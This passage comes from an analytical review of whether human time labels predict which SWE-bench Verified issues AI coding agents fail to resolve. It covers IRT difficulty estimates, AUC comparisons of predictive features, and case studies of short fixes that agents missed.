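The squared differences from the average difficulty of 3 add up to 22.5. A straight line through the 10 tasks is off by 0.5 on each, so its squared errors add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. R² is therefore 1 − 2.5/22.5, or about 0.89.

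A second example is a benchmark with only four tasks. Two take 10 minutes and have difficulties of 2.5 and 3.5, and two take 32 minutes and have difficulties of 3 and 4. The rule connecting time and difficulty is the same as before. The squared differences from the average difficulty now add up to only 1.25, while the squared differences from the line still add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, so R² falls to 0.2. The 32-minute tasks are harder on average, but the easier of them is easier than the harder 10-minute task.

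This is why METR's R² of 0.83 would shrink to about 0.4 on the SWE-bench Verified labels. BRIDGE's 0.81 would shrink to about 0.35, a correlation of about 0.6.

The forecast is lower if the true times differ less than the labels imply, as METR's timings suggest. Shrinking the spread of the labels to match those timings reduces the expected R² to about 0.08 and the correlation to about 0.3. This lower estimate depends on only six timed issues, but it shows that human time could be closely related to difficulty in general and still be a weak predictor of which SWE-bench issues are harder.

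The narrow range also helps explain BRIDGE's low accuracy. A typical error of a factor of four matters little when tasks range from a second to 30 hours. But the bucket from 15 minutes to 1 hour is only a factor of four wide, so an error of that size can move any issue in it to another bucket.

### The argument for a straight line

Liu, Gala and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why difficulty should rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of success are a(θ − b), so ability θ is on a log scale. If models' capability grows exponentially over the years, θ rises linearly with the date. METR found that time horizons also grow exponentially, so the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the date too. Ability would therefore be linearly related to the logarithm of the horizon. Difficulty b is on the same scale as ability, so it should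 have the same relation to the logarithm of human time.

The argument is weak as independent support because it partly assumes its conclusion. METR calculates horizons with a formula that already treats the logarithm of human time as a task's difficulty. The other premise, that capability grows exponentially, is also an assumption about how θ changes. We also can't tell from a trend in the best models over several years whether a particular 40-minute task is harder than a particular 20-minute one. The support for the straight line comes from the fit on METR's tasks.

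That fit may also be misleading for short tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. If that holds, a small error in b can change the predicted time from 5 minutes to 25. A single straight line for all tasks is therefore least reliable for the two shortest buckets, which hold most of the benchmark's issues.

BRIDGE also reproduces METR's growth trend, with the time horizon doubling about every six months. This is some evidence that the trend isn't specific to METR's tasks, since BRIDGE estimates ability from several benchmarks. But BRIDGE's time estimates rely on METR's human times, so it can't confirm that those times are right. The best model in the BRIDGE data, Claude Opus 4.5, has a horizon of roughly two hours. METR estimates 4 hours 49 minutes for the same model, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25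 minutes. BRIDGE's estimate is within that interval but less than half of METR's central estimate.

### Issues that no agent resolves

If every agent fails to fix an issue, the results show only that it is too hard for those agents. A difficulty of 5 fits the failures well, a difficulty of 10 fits them slightly better, and the fit keeps improving as the difficulty rises, so there is no best value. BRIDGE gets a finite estimate because its method starts with a prior, which is an assumption about how difficulties are distributed. The estimate for such an issue depends heavily on that prior.

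Liu, Gala and colleagues excluded unsolved Cybench puzzles for this reason, but they included all 500 SWE-bench issues in their comparison with the time buckets. Some of the predicted times reach 64 hours, more than twice the length of METR's longest task, and no human times support the conversion at that length.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* avoids the problem by leaving out the 32 issues on which all 134 submissions had the same result. The weakest submission resolved only two issues, so at least 30 of the 32 were resolved by none. Leaving them out makes the difficulty estimates more reliable, but it also removes the issues most important to explain in a study of failure. For a rank correlation, the simplest solution is to keep the unresolved issues and rank them as tied for hardest.

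An issue can also go unsolved because a fault makes it impossible to pass, such as a test that rejects correct fixes. IRT would give it an extremely high difficulty estimate, although an engineer might fix the underlying bug in ten minutes.

### Do different agents find the same issues hard?

There is good evidence that different groups of agents tend to struggle with the same issues. Lee and colleagues took the 125 agent configurations that had results for all 500 issues, split them into groups in four ways, and found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between the groups' failure rates. Without this overlap, there would be no single model-derived difficulty to compare with human time.

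| Groups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 12 agents with OpenAI models and 9 with Anthropic models, same scaffold | 0.81 |
| 41 agents using mini-SWE-agent and 84 using other scaffolds | 0.91 |
| Earlier and later submissions | 0.92 |
| Agents with lower and higher overall resolve rates | 0.89 |

The lowest value comes from the smallest groups, where a failure rate can take only 10 or 13 different values, so rough measurement explains part of the disagreement. Later agents fail less often, but mostly on the same issues as earlier ones. These are failure rates, not IRT difficulties, but the Rasch model would rank the issues the same way when every agent has tried every issue.

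The correlation between stronger and weaker agents compares two groups of about 60, so it is weak evidence about the few agents at the top. SWE-bench Verified also measures those agents less precisely. In the fit by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the benchmark gives the most information about agents slightly below the median. The standard error of the ability estimate is 0.060 for a median agent and 0.092 for one in the top ten.

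Discrimination also depends on which agents one compares. The issues that all or none of the top ten agents resolve have an average discrimination of 2.52, compared with 1.82 for the issues on which the top ten differ. The first group separates weak agents from strong ones very well but doesn't help rank the strongest. Difficulty and discrimination can therefore describe the whole leaderboard accurately and still help little in predicting which issues the next leading model will fail to resolve.

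### The time labels of the easiest and hardest issues

No one seems to have published a correlation between IRT difficulty and the four time buckets. *Coding Agents Have Converged* comes closest, comparing the time labels of issues that the top ten submissions resolved or failed. Of the 285 issues that all ten resolved, 49% are labeled under 15 minutes and none over 4 hours. Of the 51 that none resolved, 14% are labeled under 15 minutes and 33% over an hour. The labels of the other 164 issues, which some but not all of the ten resolved, are in between.

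A rough calculation from these shares and the known bucket sizes gives the time label an AUC of about 0.75 for distinguishing issues that all ten submissions failed from issues that all ten resolved. That is only moderately good, given that the comparison leaves out the 164 issues of intermediate difficulty.

Ranking the 500 issues by whether all, some or none of the ten submissions resolved them gives a rank correlation with the time label of between 0.28 and 0.35. The exact value depends on how many of the long issues all ten submissions resolved, which is uncertain. Three levels of difficulty and a few time buckets produce many ties, so even the best possible match would reach only about 0.77. A finer measure of difficulty would probably give a somewhat higher correlation.

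The narrow range of times explains the low correlation better than unstable model results do. The narrow range alone could lower the correlation to about 0.6, or to about 0.3 if METR's six timings are typical. If rankings from different groups of agents correlate at 0.8 to 0.9, noise in those rankings would reduce the correlation with human time by about a tenth at most, which is too little to explain why it is so low. Errors in the labels would lower it further. Human and model difficulty may also really differ, but it is hard to estimate by how much without measured times for many more issues.

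On SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance jobs, human time and model success seem to be unrelated. According to METR, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with models' success rate. METR had expected price to be a decent proxy for engineers' hours and has no explanation for the result. The reason may be that price is only a rough measure of effort.

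## Do other features of an issue predict failure better than human time?

On SWE-bench Verified, predictors that combine an issue's text, the repository, the tests and the reference patch separate failures from successes better than the human-time label. Much of their advantage comes from the tests and the patch, which don't exist until someone has fixed the issue. With only the issue text and the repository, the best published predictor does about as well as the time label or slightly better. No published study seems to put the label and these features in one model, so this comparison relies on separate results.

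### How an AUC can be high without any information about the issues

Most of these predictors estimate a difficulty for each issue and combine it with each agent's ability, as item response theory (IRT) does. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show how differences in ability alone can raise an AUC that is pooled over several agents. If agent a succeeds on task t and agent a′ fails on task t′, the pooled AUC is

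AUC = P(θₐ − b̂ₜ > θₐ′ − b̂ₜ′)

where θ is an agent's ability and b̂ is a task's predicted difficulty. If a predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the two difficulties cancel out. The AUC is then just the chance that the success came from a stronger agent than the failure did. This explains the 0.715 in their data, which cover 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks.

Two agents from the earlier tables show how large the effect can be. Claude Opus 4.5 resolves 382 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o with Agentless resolves 181. Suppose a predictor rates every attempt by GPT-4o as more likely to fail than every attempt by Claude, whatever the issue. The 563 successes and 437 failures form 246,031 pairs:

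- In 121,858 pairs, Claude succeeded and GPT-4o failed, so the predictor is right.
- In 21,358 pairs, GPT-4o succeeded and Claude failed, so it is wrong.
- In the other 102,815 pairs, both attempts come from the same agent, so the predictor gives a tie.

A predictor that uses only agents' ability, with no information about the issues, has an AUC of 0.70, counting ties as half. This isn't directly comparable to the time label's AUCs of 0.67 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT-4o, which are calculated across issues for one agent at a time. On that test, the ability-only predictor would get exactly 0.5.

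The pooled comparison is fair if the time label is combined with the same information about ability. For these two agents, ranking each attempt by its agent's resolve rate on issues in the same time bucket raises the pooled AUC from 0.70 to 0.78, so the label contributes 0.08.

Pooling several benchmarks inflates the AUC further. Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark and got an AUC of 0.806, although this can't distinguish tasks within a benchmark. They recommend rank correlations within each benchmark instead.

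### What the issue text, code, tests and patch each add

Ge and colleagues report pooled AUCs, but they also report the AUC from agent ability alone, which makes their results much easier to interpret. They first fitted the Rasch model to existing results to get a difficulty for each issue. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 grade each issue on several scales. The "debugging complexity" scale runs from 1 for an obvious cause to 5 for a bug that requires deep investigation. Others cover how much of the solution the issue text gives away, how much specialised knowledge the fix requires and how complex the code change is. GPT-5.4 also explored the repository and graded features such as how spread out the fix was likely to be.

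A linear regression was trained on four fifths of the issues to predict difficulty from these grades, then tested on the remaining fifth. The grades alone gave an AUC of 0.840. Adding an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the issue text and the reference patch, gave 0.841. Agent ability alone gave 0.718, and an IRT model fitted to all the results gave 0.945.

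They also tested each source of information separately by having the model redo the grades without seeing the omitted sources. The table shows these results and a calculation for the time label.

| Information used in addition to agent ability | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.718 |
| Time label (eight agents, see below) | 0.777 |
| Issue text | 0.786 |
| Issue text and repository | 0.797 |
| Issue text, repository and tests | 0.833 |
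| Issue text, repository, tests and reference patch | 0.845 |
| The results themselves (IRT) | 0.945 |

The value for the time label comes from eight agents that resolve between 19% and 76% of the issues and have resolve rates by time bucket in the earlier tables. Five are from *Multi-SWE-bench*, and the other three are Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the Vals AI leaderboard. GPT OSS 120B and a few others also qualify, but these eight cover the range. For these agents, ability alone gives an AUC of 0.714, almost the same as in the data of Ge and colleagues. Ranking attempts by each agent's resolve rate in each time bucket raises the AUC to 0.777.

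The time label therefore adds about 0.06 to the AUC, the issue text adds 0.07, and all four sources together add 0.13. The difference between the label and the issue text is too small to matter, because the two figures come from different sets of agents. The difference between the label and all four sources is much larger and is good evidence that the label misses a lot of what makes an issue hard for agents.

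The tests and the patch seem to contain much of the same information. Adding the tests to the issue text and repository raises the AUC by 0.036, but removing them from the full set lowers it by only 0.008. Removing the patch lowers it by 0.012.

The predictor also had an advantage over OpenAI's annotators. It learned which grades go with failure from agents' results on about 400 other issues, many from the same projects. The annotators had no such results, and they were estimating an engineer's time. They might have predicted failure better if asked which issues an agent would fail.

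Language models' grades are more useful here than GPT-5.2's time estimates were in BRIDGE, because a grade can help predict failure even if it is wrong in absolute terms. If a model rates every bug as harder than it is, the regression can correct for that as long as harder bugs still get higher grades.

### Scattered patches and large repositories

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) uses simple measurements instead of a language model's grades. Its 45,769 tasks come from a public collection of attempts by one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B with the OpenHands scaffold. The agent averaged about five attempts per task. It solved half of the tasks on every attempt and never solved a third of them.

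They measured 54 features of each task and trained a model based on decision trees to predict whether the agent would solve it at least once. On tasks held back for testing, the model had these AUCs:

| Features | Number of features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the issue | 27 | 0.599 |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 |
| Reference patch | 13 | 0.846 |
| Patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 |
| All | 54 | 0.863 |

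The three most important features were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate places the patch changes, and the average distance between those places in a file. Higher values of each made failure more likely. The most important repository feature was the number of top-level folders. For one task from Nikola, a program that builds websites, the model predicted only a 1.3% chance of success even though the patch was moderate in size, largely because the repository has so many top-level folders.

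These AUCs come from a single agent, so differences in ability between agents can't inflate them. However, the AUCs aren't comparable with the time label's 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified, because roughly four fifths of the tasks come from SWE-smith, whose bugs are artificial, and the rest come from real code changes. A predictor may do well partly by distinguishing the two kinds of task, much as Krsteski and Meyer's benchmark averages did.

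The high AUC for repository features may also be misleading. The 45,769 tasks come from 1,553 repositories, about 29 each, and Al-Haque and Johnson split them at random, so most repositories probably appear in both the training and the test data. Features such as the number of files hardly change between tasks from the same repository, so they can identify it. The model could then learn which repositories this agent usually fails on without learning why. Testing it on repositories absent from the training data would show how much of the 0.839 AUC remains.

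Al-Haque and Johnson found a low AUC for the issue text, while Ge and colleagues found the text quite useful, probably because the two studies measured different things. Al-Haque and Johnson counted features they chose as signs of ambiguity, such as pronouns per sentence and words with several possible references. A language model's grades can reflect whether the issue text names the faulty function or suggests a fix, but these counts don't.

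Other studies also find that real issues with larger patches are resolved less often. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which introduced a regularly updated version of the benchmark, reports that an agent resolved 48% of issues whose patch changes fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose patch changes three or more files or more than 100 lines. *Multi-SWE-bench* found that the resolution rate also fell as patches got longer in most of its languages.

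However, patch size may not itself cause the failures. In a study of one agent on SWE-bench Verified, *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports that the resolve rate fell from 81.7% when the agent's own patch (not the reference patch) was one to four lines long to 41.7% when it was over 100 lines. When a regression also included how often other agents had solved each issue, patch size was no longer a statistically significant predictor. Large patches seem to be more common on issues that are also hard for other reasons, and other agents' results seem to measure that difficulty more directly.

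The number of files the reference patch changes is a worse predictor than the time label. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, compared the two on all 500 issues for three agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the agents, OpenHands, resolved 58% of the issues whose patch changes one file and 25% of the others. This split gives an AUC of only about 0.58, because 86% of the issues, including most of those OpenHands failed to fix, have one-file patches. The time label has an AUC of about 0.68 for the same agent.

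The length of the issue text does not consistently predict failure. Liu and colleagues found the highest resolve rates for the shortest texts, lower rates up to about 500 tokens (pieces of words), and higher rates again beyond that. They suggest that the longest texts often include error logs and steps that make the fix easier to find. But in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), longer texts were associated with more failures. Across 239 tasks with 36 attempts each, the rank correlation between text length and success was −0.43 within repositories, compared with −0.35 for the number of files in the reference patch. These tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. Even the tasks that agents solved at least once had a median of seven files in the patch, so a longer text may describe more work.

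### Predictions for issues from another benchmark

A predictor trained on some issues from SWE-bench Verified may learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Lee and colleagues tested this by dividing 2,594 Python issues into four parts, training on three and predicting the failure rates of the fourth. Their 151 features cover the issue text, the repository and its history, the tests and the reference patch. Their predictor adds up a separate curve for each feature, so they can calculate each feature's contribution.

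| Part left out of training | Issues | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.621 |
| Rest of SWE-bench Lite | 207 | 0.541 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 1,587 | 0.566 |
| SWE-bench-Live Lite | 300 | 0.476 |

The first three parts come from the same twelve projects, so they aren't really separate benchmarks. The 0.476 on SWE-bench-Live Lite is a better guide to how the method would do on new issues.

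The 0.621 on SWE-bench Verified is clearly better than the time label's result. The label's rank correlation with a coarser measure of difficulty on the same issues is between 0.28 and 0.35, or 0.36 to 0.45 after dividing by 0.77, the highest value possible with such coarse categories.

Lee and colleagues also used their predictions to help an agent with nine difficult issues. They gave the agent extra tools for finding the fault, making the change or checking it, depending on which kind of feature contributed most to the predicted difficulty. The agent succeeded in 79.6% of 225 attempts with the tools, compared with 54.7% of 225 attempts without them. But they didn't test mismatched tools, so tools chosen at random might have helped just as much.

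Ge and colleagues' predictions fell much further short of the IRT model's on a new benchmark than on new issues from a familiar one. A predictor trained on their grades for three other benchmarks reached an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of software issues. A baseline that used only each model's average success rate reached 0.571, and an IRT model that had seen the results reached 0.913. The grades improved considerably on the baseline, but Ge and colleagues describe the predictions for new benchmarks as a coarse first estimate.

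### Which information exists before the fix

When a manager decides whether to give an issue to an agent, the reference patch and its tests do not exist yet. Features based on them are useful for building benchmarks from already fixed issues, but not for predicting whether an agent will fix a new one.

The time label also depends on the fix, which OpenAI's annotators had seen, so it is best compared with the predictor that uses all four sources. That predictor's AUC is 0.845, and the label's is 0.777. The predictor that uses only the issue text and repository has an AUC of 0.797, which is more notable because it slightly exceeds the label's without using the fix. It would be fairer to compare this predictor with an engineer's estimate made from only the issue and the repository, but we can't tell from the labels how good such estimates would be.

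The features that Lee and colleagues use depend much more on the fix. The table shows how much each group of features contributes to their predictions and how closely that contribution follows the failure rate.

| Feature group | Share of total contribution | Rank correlation with failure rate | Requires the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and structure of the code change | 26.9% | 0.41 | Yes |
| Tests | 20.1% | 0.34 | Yes |
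| Gap between issue text and solution | 13.9% | 0.35 | Yes |
| Clues to where the change belongs | 13.5% | 0.26 | Yes |
| Repository structure and history | 11.0% | 0.03 | Partly |
| Issue text | 10.0% | 0.05 | No |
| Combinations of the above | 4.5% | 0.20 | Partly |

Features of the issue text alone are almost unrelated to failure here. As in the study by Al-Haque and Johnson, they are mostly measurements such as length, readability and whether the text contains an error message. Features that compare the text with the solution are more useful, such as whether the issue mentions the files that the patch changes. A language model that grades the issue text may be roughly estimating how it compares with the solution.

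Krsteski and Meyer predicted task difficulty using only information available before an agent starts, across benchmarks that also cover mathematics, web browsing and office work. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an analysis of each task, then used smaller language models to measure how predictable each word of the analysis was from the words before it. Predictions based on these measurements and other features of the task description had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.40 within benchmarks the predictor had trained on and 0.23 on new ones. The length of the description alone gave about 0.1.

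Human time may do better than that. For 1,676 tasks with human times, Krsteski and Meyer found an average rank correlation of 0.46 between IRT difficulty and human time on the benchmark they left out, although the correlation varied widely between benchmarks. The two results come from different sets of tasks. Krsteski and Meyer's set includes METR's tasks, whose lengths vary far more than those in SWE-bench Verified, so other features have more room to improve on human time in SWE-bench Verified.

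Using the reference answer doesn't always improve predictions of difficulty much. *Messier* (2026), which describes the collection of results behind that study, predicted difficulty within benchmarks from the text of the instructions and scored 0.263, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding the reference answer and descriptions of the environment raised the score only to 0.298. These predictions used embeddings, which may miss details of an answer that affect difficulty, such as how many places a patch changes.

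### The time label and other features in one model

To test whether the time label adds to the other features, one would fit the same model with and without it and compare the predictions on projects not used in training. If the label improved the predictions, the annotators' judgment would contain information that measurable features such as patch size don't.

Mehtiyev and Assunção come close to this comparison. They recorded 90 features of every issue in SWE-bench Verified. Among issues with small patches, they compared 12 that none of their 19 agents resolved to 25 similar ones that all 19 resolved. The features did not include the time label, but all 12 unresolved issues are labeled as taking under an hour, so no one could have predicted that they were unusually hard from the label or patch size.

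Only five of the 90 features differed significantly between the resolved and unresolved issues, and four of those concern the tests. For example, the fix had to make an average of 2.4 tests pass for unresolved issues, compared with 1.2 for resolved ones. One would expect four or five of 90 features to reach this level of significance by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the differences in the number of these tests and the number of test files. The fifth difference is that unresolved issues more often included code to reproduce the bug, which one would expect to make them easier to fix.

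Ge and colleagues did include a human difficulty label (easy, medium or hard) for one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Claude's input included this label when it graded the tasks. Ge and colleagues did not measure how much the label contributed, and it isn't an estimate of time.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the time label would add little to a model that already has the issue text and the patch. A model in *SWE-smith* predicts the label from these two sources correctly about three quarters of the time, so they already contain much of the label's information. In the remaining quarter, annotators may have made errors, or they may have recognised a difficulty that the text and patch don't make obvious. Cases of hidden difficulty would be the most useful for predicting failure, but distinguishing them from errors would require measured times or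 several new estimates for the same issues.

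## Which issues are quick for people but hard for models, and the reverse?

Issues that are quick for people but hard for models often need only a few changed lines, in a different place from where the symptom appears. Others depend on an unwritten requirement. The reverse cases are harder to document, but they seem to include jobs that take people a long time because there is a lot to read, remember and edit, although no single step is difficult.

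### Short fixes that 19 agents missed

In the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, all 19 agents failed on the same 12 small-patch issues. Four of these were estimated to take an engineer under 15 minutes. The agents ranged from one built on Claude 3 Opus, which resolved 15% of the benchmark, to one built on Claude Opus 4.5, which resolved 79%. The table compares the best agent's attempt at each of these four issues with the reference patch.

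| Issue | Lines in the reference patch | What the agent changed | What the reference patch changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib-23476 | 3 | Code that displays a figure | Code that saves a figure |
| django-13794 | 6 | The symptom | The root cause |
| django-14792 | 7 | Code that uses a value | Code that produces the value |
| django-10999 | 7 | What the issue suggested | A redesign of that part |

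The first issue comes from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, such as those on recent Macs, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution internally and keeps the original value in a separate variable. When a user saves the figure with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects, Matplotlib stores the doubled value. Loading the figure doubles it again, so the resolution goes from 200 to 400 to 800. The reference patch restores the original value just before saving.

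The best agent worked on this issue for 61 steps. It found the right file and understood that the resolution was doubling, but it tried to stop the doubling by editing four files that handle figure display. The doubling is deliberate because high-resolution screens need it, and the bug is only that the doubled value gets saved.

In all 12 cases the best agent found the file that the reference patch changes, and in 10 it edited that file. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the failures to poor judgment about the architecture, meaning the agent made its change at the wrong level of the program or with the wrong scope. In one of the other two cases, the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, and in the other, the agent used the wrong commands for typesetting mathematics.

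This diagnosis fits the Matplotlib case well, but it partly restates the failure. If an agent finds the right file and its patch still fails, the patch will nearly always look like the wrong kind of change next to the reference patch. The diagnosis would be more convincing if someone could use it to predict failures before seeing the patches.

The four issues may also take people longer than their labels imply, since the annotators had seen the reference patches. Nobody seems to have timed an engineer on these four.

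### Were the tests fair?

An issue that no agent resolves may have a faulty test. Brand and Denain found 85 issues that none of the five leading submissions in mid-2025 had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid because the issue text was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. At that rate, one or two of the four issues above would be invalid. The true rate could be higher for short issues, since invalidity is a more likely explanation when every agent fails at a supposedly trivial fix than when every agent fails at a hard one.

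One of Brand and Denain's 14 issues is very probably django-10999, although they don't name it. They describe an issue that reports a problem with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. This matches Mehtiyev and Assunção's account, in which the agent followed the issue's suggestion and the reference patch went further. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, and a careful engineer might have thought of negative minutes too. Still, this failure is poor evidence that models lack some skill.

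The test for matplotlib-23476 seems fair. The reported bug is that a figure's resolution changes when a user saves and reloads it, so a test that requires the resolution to stay the same adds no requirement beyond the report. The published descriptions of django-13794 and django-14792 are too brief to tell whether their tests are fair.

Most of the 55 issues that all 19 agents failed can be solved. Claude Opus 5 fails only 15 of the 500 issues on the Vals AI leaderboard, so it must have resolved at least 40 of the 55, though it may have reproduced some of the fixes from its training data. It fails three or four of the issues estimated to take an engineer under 15 minutes, but the leaderboard's totals don't show whether these are the ones in the table.

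### Long issues that strong models resolve

On the same leaderboard, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 resolves all 45 issues estimated to take more than an hour, so each is a long issue that a strong model can resolve. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the labels of 40 issues. Those labeled 1 to 4 hours include astropy-13398, from an astronomy library, and django-15629, so DeepSeek's model must have resolved both. Mehtiyev and Assunção explained why agents failed on particular short issues, but no published study seems to explain how agents resolved particular long ones, so the reasons have to come from less direct evidence.

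One reason is that the tests can require less work than the developers did. In a study of three agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Liu and colleagues looked at 13 issues that Agentless resolved and that the developers had fixed by changing several files. In 12 of them, Agentless passed the tests by editing a single file. Annotators who saw the reference patch would have counted the work in every file, so the model may have done a smaller job than the one they estimated. Liu and colleagues caution that the smaller fixes may be less general or harder to maintain.

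People also spend time on things that take a model very little time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the people METR recorded working on its own tasks spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one port to another), even though METR had designed the tasks to need little background knowledge. A model that already has this information doesn't need to spend that time, even if the rest of the task is just as hard for it.

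In issue 1 from METR's internal repository, one stage of a data pipeline crashed because it tried to save a plot in a folder that didn't exist. The error message in the issue includes the stage, the command and the missing path, and the fix is apparently to create the folder first. A skilled newcomer needed 81 minutes to fix this, but o1 usually succeeded, probably in part because it had learned about the repository's tools in training.

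Routine work isn't always easy for models, however, as the failures on METR's Issue 11 show. That issue only asked for simple comments. Nobody has sorted the 45 long issues in SWE-bench Verified into routine and difficult ones, so it is only a plausible guess that strong models do best on the routine ones.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A person who has worked on a project knows many things that aren't written in an issue. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, includes a direct test of how much this matters. One task required the program to use a particular fallback when its first choice wasn't available, but the original instructions left this out, and no agent had solved the task. After the revision added the requirement to the instructions, all five systems tested solved it. The amount of code to write was the same, so the missing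 sentence accounts for most of the difficulty. However, this is only one task, and the five systems may also be stronger than the earlier ones.

Some conventions are visible in the code if an agent looks for them. In django-13551, password reset links stayed valid after the user changed their email address. The agent's fix read a field called `email` from the user's record. But a Django project can give that field another name, which Django's `get_email_field_name()` function returns. The agent's fix works for the case in the issue but fails for projects that name the field differently. Someone who works on Django regularly would probably know at once to use `get_email_field_name()`.

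In django-11239, the agent had to pass security settings to psql, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases. It passed them as command-line arguments, but psql reads them from environment variables, settings that a program inherits from the system around it. Liu and colleagues classify this failure as insufficient domain knowledge.

Their follow-up experiment suggests a different explanation. They added a second agent that reviewed the first one's plans. The reviewer pointed out that psql needs environment variables, and the first agent then fixed the issue. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model had the knowledge but didn't use it when it planned the fix alone.

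METR saw something similar on its own tasks. In one, the instructions told agents that a document in the working folder described an interface they had to use. The agents typically guessed how the interface worked and read the document only after an error. In a repository, a wrong guess about a convention may not cause an error until the hidden tests run.

### The same fix with a shorter request

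In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the information in a request matters. They took 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and rewrote the issues to resemble the requests that developers type to coding agents, keeping the same reference patch for every version of a task. Real requests are often as short as "this crashes on empty input—fix it." Of the 718 they sampled, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with minor details such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues.

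All seven models tested did worse with the realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of the seven, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features.

The wording itself had little effect. When Kim and colleagues rewrote the issues in a casual style but kept all the information, resolve rates for four of the models stayed the same on average for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points for features. None of these changes was statistically significant. They then removed one kind of information at a time from the bug reports:

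- Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's system and other extra information lowered the resolve rate by 1.8 points in total.
- Removing the description of what the program should do instead lowered it by another 8 points.

It makes sense that the desired behavior matters most. Agents can often reproduce a bug by themselves, but they can't always tell from the code which of several reasonable behaviors the developers wanted. Some of the lost points probably come from patches that satisfy the short request but fail tests written for the original one.

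Mehtiyev and Assunção found that issues no agent resolved contained code to reproduce the bug more often than similar issues that every agent resolved. The small effect of reproduction steps also helps explain this odd result. If such code hardly helps agents, it can easily be more common among hard issues.

The experiment shows that a task can become harder for models even when the reference patch stays the same. It doesn't show that people and models diverge, because Kim and colleagues didn't time any people on the short requests. A person would probably also need longer, or would ask what the program should do, which the agents in this experiment couldn't. The time labels don't help here, because they were estimated on the assumption that the issue is clear. An estimate of ten minutes for a clear issue may be a poor guide to how a model will perform when a colleague reports the same bug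 in one line. The seven models did not include the strongest ones of 2026, which may be better at working out what the user wants.

### Small fixes that are hard to find

Some bugs take much longer to find than to fix. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) consists of 200 bugs in real web applications, chosen to be hard to find but obvious once someone sees them. In one, a user shares a board, but it never appears in the recipient's sidebar because the program saves the membership without adding the board there. The fix is a single function call. Anyone who estimated the time from the patch alone would put this bug in the shortest time bucket.

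The study by Liu and colleagues has the best evidence on how often agents failed because they looked in the wrong place. Four researchers examined 150 issues that at least one of the three agents had failed to fix, and sorted 342 errors into 25 types. They grouped the types by stage: finding the fault, writing the repair, and testing and revising it. All three agents used a 2024 model, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

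On issues estimated to take under 15 minutes, about 40% of the errors by the two agents that chose their own actions occurred while they were trying to locate the fault. This share was generally lower on longer issues. For OpenHands, the share of errors made while testing and revising rose from 27% on the shortest issues to 64% on those estimated at an hour or more. The sample contains only 38 short issues and 20 long ones, so these percentages are uncertain.

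The examples show how details in an issue can mislead an agent:

- In pylint-6386, the report concerned an option called "verbose". The agent searched for that word and changed a file that describes the options, but the bug was in three other files that process them.
- In sympy-12420, the program crashed in one file because another file had passed it an empty list of values. The agent changed the file where the crash occurred.
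- In scikit-learn-25102, the person who reported the problem also proposed a detailed solution that was wrong, and the agent followed it.

People can make the same mistakes, but maintainers are less likely to because they know what each part of the program is responsible for.

Later agents seem to have become much better at finding the right file. In the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, the best agents found it in all 12 of the small-patch issues they failed. They more often had trouble deciding what to change there. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because the later one covered only the best agent on each issue and only single-file patches.

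### Missing feedback

An engineer fixing a chart can look at it and immediately notice a mistake. Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes checked only that the program had produced an image, not whether the image was right. Missing this kind of feedback can make an issue much harder for an agent without adding much to the time an engineer needs. The Matplotlib bug above may be another example, because it appears on high-resolution screens and agents usually work without a screen.

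METR also found that models struggled when they had no easy way to check their work. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required guessing a hidden function, with a penalty for each attempt to learn more about it. In 16 of the 32 failed o1 runs that METR sorted by cause, the model gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it properly. For an older version of GPT-4, the most common cause was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 of its 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32.

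Feedback can also mislead an agent. On the 12 issues studied by Mehtiyev and Assunção, the agents' patches passed the tests the agents had written. An agent that has misunderstood the bug will usually write a test based on the same misunderstanding, so passing it is weak evidence that the patch is correct.

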